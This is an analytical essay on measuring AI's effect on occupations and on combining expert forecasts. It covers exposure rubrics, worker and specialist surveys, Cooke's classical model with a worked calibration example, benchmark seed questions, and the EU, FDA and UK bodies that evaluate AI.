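The household budget shows how much a score depends on the method. Suppose a debt adviser takes an hour to estimate a family's budget, but 25 minutes with a chatbot, including the time to check its figures. Under Eloundou and colleagues' rubric, the task is directly exposed and scores 1 because the chatbot saves at least half the time. If checking takes 15 minutes longer, the saving falls to a third. The score then drops to 0.5 if better software could halve the time, and to 0 if it could not. The ILO's scale has no such threshold. Its score of 0.64 is an estimate of how far AI could do the task without the adviser, and a slower check wouldn't necessarily change it. Averaging the two scores would make no sense because they measure different things.

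### What workers want and what AI can do

In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers how much they wanted AI to do tasks they knew from their own jobs. They also asked 52 AI specialists, from universities and companies, how far AI could do the same 844 tasks. The two sets of answers, collected for the Stanford database WORKBank, had a correlation of only 0.17. This doesn't show that the groups disagree about AI's abilities, because a graphic designer can believe that AI draws well and still want to do the drawing.

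Both groups also used a five-point scale of human involvement, from H1, where AI handles the task alone, to H5, where it can't function without continuous human involvement. Their majority ratings matched on 26.9% of tasks. This is very little agreement, since random choices would match 20% of the time, and more often if both groups favoured the middle of the scale. The workers chose more human involvement on 47.5% of tasks and less on about a quarter.

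Part of the gap could come from the wording. Shao and colleagues asked workers how much collaboration would be "needed to complete this task effectively", but treat the answers as what workers desired. The specialists also did not agree closely with one another. On Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance, their ratings scored 0.51 for human involvement and 0.54 for capability, even after extra reviews to reduce inconsistency.

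In early 2025, the specialists most often rated computer programmers' tasks H1, meaning that AI could handle them alone. In the same months, METR's trial found that AI slowed experienced programmers down on projects they knew well. O\*NET's descriptions may have suggested simpler programs than the ones in the trial, but someone who maintains programs like those in the trial would have known the difference. Mathematicians were one of only two occupations whose tasks the specialists most often rated H5. Within about a year, AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture on its own. The H5 rating may have been fair when the specialists gave it, but a government that used it to plan ten years of university places would have been relying on a rating that was soon out of date.

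### Other people's jobs

People might naturally think other jobs are easier to automate than their own, since they know the complications of their own work. The ILO's survey offers some indirect evidence on this. Most respondents saw little chance that generative AI would replace them within five years, though clerical workers were more worried. But 57% also expected it to have little or no effect on jobs in their field, so they weren't making an exception for themselves.

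Another result gives reason to doubt that practitioners always protect their own work when they rate it. People who did similar work in their own jobs tended to rate a task as easier to automate than people who did not, especially if they used generative AI often. However, Gmyrek and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, and few respondents had experience of the tasks they rated.

The differences between men and women fit the theory better. Men scored clerical tasks higher than women did, and women scored craft work and machine operation higher than men did. In each case, the higher scores came from the sex that gave fewer of the answers. But men and women in the same broad occupational group often do different tasks, which could explain the pattern without any bias.

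A proper test would ask the same people to rate their own tasks and a stranger's, then have AI attempt both. Neither the ILO nor Stanford did this. Shao and colleagues found that workers were somewhat less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed (a correlation of −0.28) or tasks whose loss might threaten their job (−0.22). Those feelings could also affect how workers judge AI's capability, but the correlations are weak.

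### Where people have used AI

Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) checked the 2023 ratings against records of the tasks people used its model Claude for. Tasks with a score of 1 accounted for 68% of use, and tasks with a score of 0 for 3%. By the human raters' labels, about 15% of all tasks scored 1 and 53% scored 0. The average task that scored 1 therefore attracted roughly 80 times as much use as the average task that scored 0.

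That is a good result for raters who knew chatbots well but knew little about most of the occupations, though it doesn't show that they were right about the time saved. METR's programmers chose to use AI on tasks where it slowed them down, and people may try a chatbot on a task and then discard the answer. Claude's users also aren't a representative sample of the workforce. Anthropic describes a score of 1 as "fully feasible" for a language model alone, which is a stronger claim than the original claim that AI could halve the time.

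Workers' wishes matched actual use much less closely. The ten WORKBank occupations whose workers most wanted automation accounted for just 1.26% of Claude use in December 2024 and January 2025. Shao and colleagues take this to mean that usage records miss what workers need. It could also mean that chatbots were bad at the tasks in those occupations, or that the occupations employ few people.

### From exposed tasks to lost jobs

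Ratings of exposure can be wrong about what AI can do, or people can draw the wrong conclusion from a correct rating. Radiology is an example of the second mistake, because AI became good at reading mammograms while the number of radiologists grew. Frey and Osborne tried to prevent this mistake. They wrote that they made "no attempt to estimate how many jobs will actually be automated" and gave only a loose timeframe of "perhaps a decade or two". But they also described 47% of jobs as "at risk" and said that most workers in transport and logistics were likely to be replaced. The BLS article reports their estimate as 47% of jobs at risk between 2010 and 2030, a firmer deadline than they gave.

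The OECD's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation* compared earlier ratings with employment in 21 countries from 2012 to 2019. Employment grew by 18% in low-risk occupations and by 6% in high-risk ones. The ratings thus identified occupations that would grow more slowly, but high-risk jobs did not disappear. Countries with more jobs at risk didn't have slower employment growth either. A separate OECD study used a measure of how much each occupation relies on the abilities in which AI had made the most progress. Across 23 countries in the same period, it found no clear link between this exposure to AI and employment growth, though in occupations that used computers heavily, greater exposure was associated with faster growth.

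AI may not be the cause of slow growth in a high-risk occupation. The BLS article tracked employment since 1999 in occupations that writers on automation had called vulnerable, and found little sign that job losses had sped up or departed from older trends. It gives several reasons why a capable machine may not reduce employment. Demand can grow when the work gets cheaper, as with medical scans, and employers can give workers new tasks. An occupation's title may also cover very different jobs. Some estimates of the threat from self-driving lorries counted three million American drivers, but only 1.7 million drove heavy lorries, and some of those drove cement mixers or other vehicles that seldom make long motorway trips.

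All of those figures predate ChatGPT. For the period since, the economists Massenkoff and McCrory combined the 2023 ratings with recorded AI use in a report for Anthropic. According to TechInformed, they found no systematic rise in unemployment among workers in the most exposed occupations, but tentative evidence that employers had slowed their hiring of people aged 22 to 25. Both can be true because a firm can hire fewer beginners without dismissing anyone. The finding about young workers needs confirmation from other data, since Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI's effect on jobs and had to correct a chart that swapped the hiring rates of the most exposed and unexposed groups.

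The ILO estimates that a quarter of the world's workers are in occupations with some exposure to generative AI. It calls this an upper limit on the jobs that could be affected, and expects most of them to change rather than disappear. Only 3.3% of workers are in its highest exposure category, which consists mostly of clerical jobs. The BLS projects a gradual decline in American office and administrative work, of 3.9% or about 762,000 jobs between 2024 and 2034.

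Official projections have a mixed record too. Anthropic notes that past projections usually got the direction right but added little beyond what extending the existing trend would have shown. It also notes that a prominent attempt to identify jobs that could move abroad listed about a quarter of American jobs as vulnerable, yet most of those jobs had grown at a healthy rate ten years later. A ministry deciding which workers to retrain would probably learn more from tracking who employers hire, by age and occupation, than from asking another panel to rate the same tasks.

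## How should conflicting opinions be weighed and combined?

Hiring data describe the past, so a ministry will still want forecasts, and the experts it asks may disagree widely. Suppose a law firm has the same problem when it asks two experts how many of the next 100 AI-written lease reports its partners will accept without corrections. A property lawyer expects 0 to 10, and an AI researcher expects 80 to 90. The firm could count both opinions equally, or give more weight to the expert with better credentials or to the one who has done better on similar questions.

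The firm also has to decide what to average. If it averages the ends of the two ranges, it gets 40 to 50, which neither expert believes. If it averages the probabilities, it gets a forecast with about half the probability below 10 and half above 80. This preserves the disagreement, which suggests that the firm should try the AI on some leases before buying it. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) calls averaging the ranges "a very common and rather severe mistake".

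In one example, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked 48 experts how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. Averaging the experts' median estimates gave 533, but combining their probabilities gave a median close to 200, whether or not the better experts got extra weight. Over 570 questions from many fields, averaging medians typically produced an error 1.46 times as large as combining probabilities with equal weights. An organiser can therefore improve a forecast by asking each expert for a range, even before deciding whether anyone deserves extra weight.

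### Equal weights and credentials

Equal weights are simple and don't require testing the experts. Like the median of many forecasts, they work because people with different information make different mistakes, some of which cancel out. *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) reports that groups of 5 to 12 people usually get most of the benefit.

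But if every panelist's opinion gets equal weight, whoever chooses the panel also decides how much influence each profession has. If the firm asks eight lawyers and two AI researchers, the lawyers get 80% of the say. Giving each profession half would avoid that, but each AI researcher would then count four times as much as each lawyer. Neither arrangement is neutral, so the firm should at least check how much its forecast changes from one to the other.

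Weighting opinions by credentials seems more natural, and professions do it routinely. *Expert Status and Performance* (Burgman, McBride and colleagues, 2011) tested it in six workshops with 123 specialists in fields such as medicine, animal health and ecology. The participants rated how well they expected themselves and one another to do on factual questions from their field, then answered the questions. They largely agreed on who would do best, even in workshops where most people had only just met. They gave higher ratings to people with more years of experience and, less consistently, to those with more publications or better qualifications.

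These ratings were poor predictors of accuracy. After discussion, the correlation between a person's rating and the size of their errors ranged from −0.47 to 0.12, where a negative number means that highly rated people were more accurate. None of the correlations was statistically significant, but each workshop had only 13 to 25 people and at most ten questions, so only a strong relationship would have been significant. Five of the six correlations were negative, with an average of about −0.2. Status may therefore help predict accuracy, but much less than the participants thought.

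Credentials are more useful for distinguishing experts from beginners than for ranking experts. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment in which teachers at a technical institute did significantly better than their students on technical questions. A law firm can reasonably use a licence to decide whom to consult, but it has much less reason to give a senior partner's opinion twice the weight of one from a lawyer with five years' experience, especially on a question about AI.

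### How Cooke's model scores experts

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed the best-known way of weighting experts by measured performance in the late 1980s. People call it the classical model, and governments and researchers have used it for nuclear safety, food poisoning and a long volcanic eruption on the island of Montserrat. Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, explain how it works:

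1. **Seed questions.** The organisers find questions from the experts' field whose answers the organisers know, or will soon learn, and the experts don't. The law firm could use 20 batches of other AI-written documents, such as licences and guarantees, and ask how many in each 100 its partners had accepted.
2. **Three numbers.** For each question, every expert gives a low figure, with a 5% chance that the truth is lower; a middle figure, with a 50% chance; and a high figure, with a 95% chance. These are the expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles.
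3. **Calibration score.** The organisers count how often the truth fell in each of the four intervals that the three numbers create. The score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do this badly or worse.
4. **Information score.** Experts score higher for giving narrower ranges.
5. **Weights.** The organisers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually give no weight to anyone whose calibration score is below a certain threshold.
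6. **Combination.** They use the weights to average the experts' probabilities on the question they care about.

The truth should fall below a well-calibrated expert's low figure 5% of the time, between the low and middle figures 45% of the time, between the middle and high figures 45% of the time, and above the high figure 5% of the time. With 20 seed questions, that means 1, 9, 9 and 1. Suppose two experts get these results:

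| Where the truth fell | Expected | Expert A | Expert B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the low figure | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Between the low and middle figures | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Between the middle and high figures | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Above the high figure | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Calibration score | | 1 | 0.0001 |

The truth fell outside B's range ten times instead of the expected two. To turn the counts into a score, the organisers first measure how far they are from the expected ones:

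D = 2 × the sum, over the four intervals, of observed × ln(observed / expected)

For A, every ratio is 1 and ln(1) is 0, so D is 0. For B:

D = 2 × [6 ln(6/1) + 5 ln(5/9) + 5 ln(5/9) + 4 ln(4/1)] ≈ 20.8

If an expert is well calibrated and the questions are independent, D approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, which describes how far counts in four categories stray from their expected values by chance. An expert's score is the probability, under this distribution, of a D at least as large as theirs. That probability is 1 for A, whose D is 0, and about 0.0001 for B, whose D is 20.8.

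A could have achieved a perfect calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, which is why the model also has an information score. It compares the expert's probabilities with someone who knows nothing and spreads the probability evenly over all the possible answers:

Information = the sum, over the four intervals, of p × ln(p / r)

Here p is the interval's probability (0.05 or 0.45) and r is its share of the whole range. Suppose the possible answers run from 0 to 100 and A typically says 30, 50 and 70. The intervals then cover 30%, 20%, 20% and 30% of the range, and A's information score is about 0.55. If B typically says 45, 50 and 55, B's ranges are a quarter as wide and the score is about 1.76, roughly three times A's. But multiplying calibration by information gives A 0.55 (1 × 0.55) and B about 0.0002 (0.0001 × 1.76), so B's poor calibration leaves B with less than 0.04% of the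 weight despite the higher information score.

Smaller differences in calibration mean much less. Hanea and Nane describe two experts whose answers to ten seed questions were identical, except that four of one expert's middle figures were exactly right. That expert scored 0.39 and the other scored 0.83, because the model counts an exact hit as falling in the interval below the middle figure. The highest possible score with ten questions is 0.83, and a score of 1 requires at least 20 questions. Hanea and Nane therefore treat the score as a rough indication, with values below 0.05 as a warning.

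In studies from before 2006, 73% of 322 experts fell below that level. They were answering questions from their own fields, and the usual problem with such experts is that their ranges are too narrow. A confident range from a radiologist or an AI researcher deserves similar suspicion until someone has tested that person on other questions.

### Do measured weights beat equal weights?

Cooke's weights can be expected to do well on the questions used to set them. The 2022 paper on material flows criticizes early comparisons for testing the weights on those same questions. These comparisons also scored the results with the formula that had produced the weights. A fair test needs new questions, but the real answers in these studies often take decades to arrive or never do. Researchers therefore use some of the seed questions to set the weights and keep the rest for testing.

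Robert Clemen, an early critic, removed one seed question at a time and predicted its answer by weighting experts according to their performance on the others. These performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be luck. Lin and Cheng used the same method on 28 studies and found a significant advantage for performance weights, but then found no significant advantage in a set of 40.

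Colson and Cooke (2017) reply in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* that removing one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Both experts did equally well, so their combined forecast is 50%. If a tester removes one tail, the other nine tosses favour the first expert by 4 to 1, and the combined forecast gives the missing tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head has the opposite effect, so the test makes the combination look bad on every toss. The example is convincing, though it doesn't show how much of the critics' result came from this bias.

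Colson and Cooke instead used 80% of the seed questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, and repeated this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the collection and found that performance weights did better in 42 of 49. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both papers, so he had an interest in the outcome, but the data are public.

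These wins depend on the scoring formula, which multiplies calibration by information. On calibration alone, equal weights did better, with an average score of 0.54 on the test questions against 0.43 for performance weights. Performance weights won because their information score in the 33 studies was about twice as high, which roughly halves the width of a range. A law firm setting next year's budget might prefer the narrower ranges, while a hospital worried about rare but fatal errors might prefer the wider, slightly more reliable ones.

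Performance weights also do better on a simpler measure that doesn't reward narrow ranges: how close the middle estimate is to the truth. Colson and Cooke cite an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues, in which the middle estimate was closer with performance weights than with equal weights in 74% of 75 million predictions. These predictions are far from independent, because they reuse the questions in 62 studies.

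Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, argue that weighting experts unequally brings no significant benefit because reliable and valid measures of expertise are too difficult to construct. Cooke (2015), in a reply with the same title, complained that they had not used the public data on experts' performance. Cooke and his co-authors later randomly reassigned answers among the members of each panel to test whether differences in experts' performance were just luck. The gap between the best and worst members was much larger in the real panels than in the shuffled ones, so some people are consistently better at answering such questions.

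That answers part of the objection, but it doesn't show that the seed questions in a particular study measure the right skill. In four of the 33 studies, equal weights did better than performance weights, however many seed questions the researchers used to set them. Hemming and colleagues applied the model to 13 questions about the Great Barrier Reef and found that performance weights can improve a forecast but aren't guaranteed to. Forecasting tournaments give some independent support for selecting people by performance. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) found that small groups of proven forecasters did better across different ways of combining predictions, and recommends using such groups.

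An organiser with 15 or 20 good seed questions should probably use performance weights and publish the equal-weight result as well. Without good seed questions, equal weights are the safer choice.

### Why benchmark scores make poor seed questions

Benchmarks look like an ideal source of seed questions about AI because there are hundreds of them, each gives a clear number, and new results arrive every month. An organiser could ask lawyers and AI researchers to predict 20 of the next model's scores, then weight their opinions on whether the model can handle leases by the accuracy of their predictions.

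The weights would reflect skill at a different task. The model assumes that people who do well on the seed questions will do well on the real one, and Hanea and Nane see no reason to expect this if the questions differ in kind. They cite two studies in which experts who were better at estimating single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how those quantities depended on one another. Both tasks concerned the same subject, and the difference between a benchmark score and a partner's verdict on a lease report is probably greater.

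Earlier forecasts of AI's abilities support this. In 2022, AI specialists predicted benchmark scores better than superforecasters did, so weights based on the accuracy of those predictions would have favoured the specialists. But AI researchers' forecasts of METR's programming trial were further from the result than the programmers' own. Different people took part in the two exercises, so the comparison is only suggestive. In biology, someone who earned a high weight on the virology test by expecting more of AI than others did might well have been further off on the laboratory trial.

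Benchmark scores also tend to rise and fall together, because they all depend on how good the new model is. If the model is unexpectedly strong, a careful expert's predictions could be too low on 15 benchmarks at once, and the calibration score would count that single surprise as 15 separate mistakes. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) found that in simulations the usual score rejected up to 68% of well-calibrated experts at a threshold meant to reject 5%. In three real social science studies, 18 to 21 related seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

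Adding more benchmarks helps less and less. By Calleo's formula, if every pair of seed questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, then any number of them is at most as informative as about 15 independent questions. The correlation between surprises on different AI benchmarks could easily be higher than 0.25.

Better seed questions would ask about the outcome the firm cares about. They could cover acceptance rates, checking time and serious errors across several document types, months and AI systems. Including several systems would keep one unexpectedly good model from affecting every answer. The firm should also have a lawyer and an AI researcher review the questions, then leave those two off the panel because they have seen them. When a problem involves more than one discipline, Hanea and Nane recommend a balanced set of seed questions from each, or separate panels if the organisers can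 afford them.

Some questions about AI have no good seed questions. For example, nobody can test an expert on 20 past cases of AI replacing a profession. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of a workshop on estimating AI's dangers, describes the lack of known outcomes as a key unresolved challenge. For such questions, giving experts precise weights would make the forecast look more scientific than it is.

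### Getting both sides to work on the same question

Weighting only combines the opinions experts already have, so an organiser can have them share what they know before averaging their answers. In Burgman and colleagues' six workshops, participants answered privately, saw one another's estimates, discussed them with a facilitator and then answered privately again. The discussion was meant to clear up misunderstandings and share evidence, so the facilitator didn't ask for agreement. The average accuracy of the participants' estimates improved substantially in all six workshops.

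In *Diversity and expertise in binary classification problems*, Duijf models group decisions and distinguishes groups that exchange only opinions from groups that exchange the evidence behind them. Exchanging evidence can reveal that several panelists relied on the same benchmark, but this helps only if the panel counts that benchmark once, however many people mention it.

Practitioners and AI researchers can also build the test together. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), researchers showed cybersecurity experts the hardest task a hypothetical model could solve on Cybench, a benchmark of hacking problems. The experts then estimated the chance that criminals using that model would succeed in developing and deploying malicious software. Repeating this with harder tasks produced a curve that converts a benchmark score into an estimate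 of real-world risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) extends the method to more steps of an attack and uses two benchmarks. Its experts gave two rounds of estimates, with a discussion in between.

This division of labour is sensible because the AI researchers supply the score and the practitioners interpret it. A hospital could do the same by showing radiologists the hardest scans that a system reads correctly. But the curve is still a set of opinions that nobody has yet checked against actual attacks. Joint design has achieved more where people can inspect the results. FrontierCode's maintainers, for example, wrote requirements that catch bad code an automatic test would pass.

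Several kinds of expert predicted the results of METR's programming trial and Active Site's biology trial beforehand. Without those predictions, people could easily have said afterwards that they had expected AI to help so little. Organisers can also use each result later as a seed question for experts who haven't seen it. A few dozen such trials in law and medicine would give them much better seed questions than benchmarks do.

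In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what each possible result would mean. The psychologists Gary Latham and Miriam Erez had reached opposite conclusions about whether people work harder towards goals they helped to set. They ran joint experiments, published in 1988, with a colleague, Edwin Locke, as mediator. Much of the disagreement came from their instructions, because Latham had explained the reasons for the goals he assigned and Erez had simply announced them. Disputes about AI could have similar causes, for instance if a developer gives a model two pages of instructions and a lawyer types one line.

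Kahneman and Klein were also opponents when they collaborated on intuition, and they ended up agreeing on when to trust experts. The method works less well when the evidence lies far in the future. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI's long-term dangers and 11 sceptics for eight weeks. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics' estimate rose from 0.1% to 0.12%. The project identified possible events by 2030 that would change some participants' minds, but even the best of these was expected to close only about a twentieth of the gap.

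A dispute about whether AI can review leases is more like Latham and Erez's, because the two sides could settle much of it in a few months. They would need to agree on which leases to use, what instructions to give, how much time to allow for checking, and how many serious errors would count as failure.

**People trained in both fields.** Someone who has practised a profession and built AI systems can spot a badly designed test sooner than someone who has done only one of these. Such people are rare, and the workshop report lists the shortage of experts in both AI development and a particular area of risk as an obstacle to estimating AI's dangers. Their forecasting record is also mixed, since Erickson was mostly right about AI's progress in reading scans and Siegel was mostly wrong. People with both kinds of training are probably more useful for designing tests and explaining each field to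 the other than as a substitute for asking several experts.

### Whom official bodies ask now

The EU's AI Act created a scientific panel of independent experts to advise the Commission's AI Office and national authorities on general-purpose AI, which can do many different tasks. The panel can issue formal alerts about models that may pose serious risks across the EU. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, the panel has up to 60 members, who serve renewable two-year terms. At least 80% must come from the EU or the associated countries of the European Economic Area and the European Free Trade Association. Each of these countries has between one and three members, and the Commission must ensure a fair balance of men and women. The Act requires members to have scientific or technical expertise in AI and to be independent of AI companies.

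The Commission appointed 60 people to the panel on June 1, 2026. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), they have experience in advanced AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and AI's effects on society. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that the chair is Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risks, and the vice-chair is Nicolas Moës. Five members, including the chair, work or used to work at one research centre in Cambridge, according to the University of Cambridge. National quotas therefore don't guarantee that members formed their views independently.

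None of the listed fields is a profession such as medicine, law or translation. Individual members may have practised one, but the rules don't require it. Not requiring it is reasonable for judging whether a model could escape human control or help someone build a weapon, though even there the panel would need biologists and security specialists. The omission would be a serious gap if the Commission asked the panel whether AI can safely do nurses' or lawyers' work. Another drawback is that the independence rule excludes people who currently work at the companies building the most advanced models and know those models best. The panel first met in person on November 23, so it is too early to judge its advice.

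A separate Advisory Forum represents people and organisations with a stake in the rules. According to Uuk, its members elected two co-chairs in November, one to represent commercial views and the other non-commercial views. Keeping the two bodies separate helps the Commission distinguish technical advice from the views of interested parties, who also deserve to be heard in a political decision.

In the US, the FDA relies more on evidence about each medical device than on a panel's general opinion of AI. Its staff include doctors, engineers and statisticians. Companies usually seek clearance by showing that their device is as safe and effective as a similar one already on the market. For software that marks suspicious areas on scans, the evidence often includes a study in which radiologists read the same images with and without it. Such a study uses practitioners well because it measures their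 performance rather than their opinion of the product.

The evidence behind an FDA clearance or approval doesn't always show how an AI product works in other hospitals. In a 2021 analysis in *Nature Medicine*, Eric Wu and colleagues examined 130 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved from 2015 to 2020. For 126 of them, the reported evidence came only from existing data, not from following new patients. Most of the public summaries also didn't report testing at more than one site. Those figures may have improved since then. The FDA also has a Digital Health Advisory Committee of outside specialists, which first met in November 2024 to discuss devices that use generative AI.

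The FDA assesses whether a device is safe and effective for its stated use. Nobody has to show that the device saves time or that a hospital will need fewer radiologists, so the process has little need for economists or hospital managers. A politician who cites 1,400 cleared devices as proof that AI can replace doctors is crediting the FDA with a judgment it did not make.

Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body founded in 2023, runs its own tests on advanced models. It employs AI researchers and works with specialists in fields where misuse could be most dangerous, such as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity. For its first published results, in May 2024, experts wrote more than 600 private questions on chemistry and biology. Several models answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. The institute can also have specialists attack a model's safeguards or judge whether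 its answers would help someone do something dangerous.

Of the three bodies, the institute has AI researchers and practitioners working together most closely to design a test. But its practitioners come mostly from security-related fields, and it has no general remit to judge whether AI can do the work of lawyers, translators or radiologists. No official body in the EU, the US or Britain has that remit across the professions, so a bar association or health ministry that wants such a judgment has to assemble its own panel and pay for the trials.
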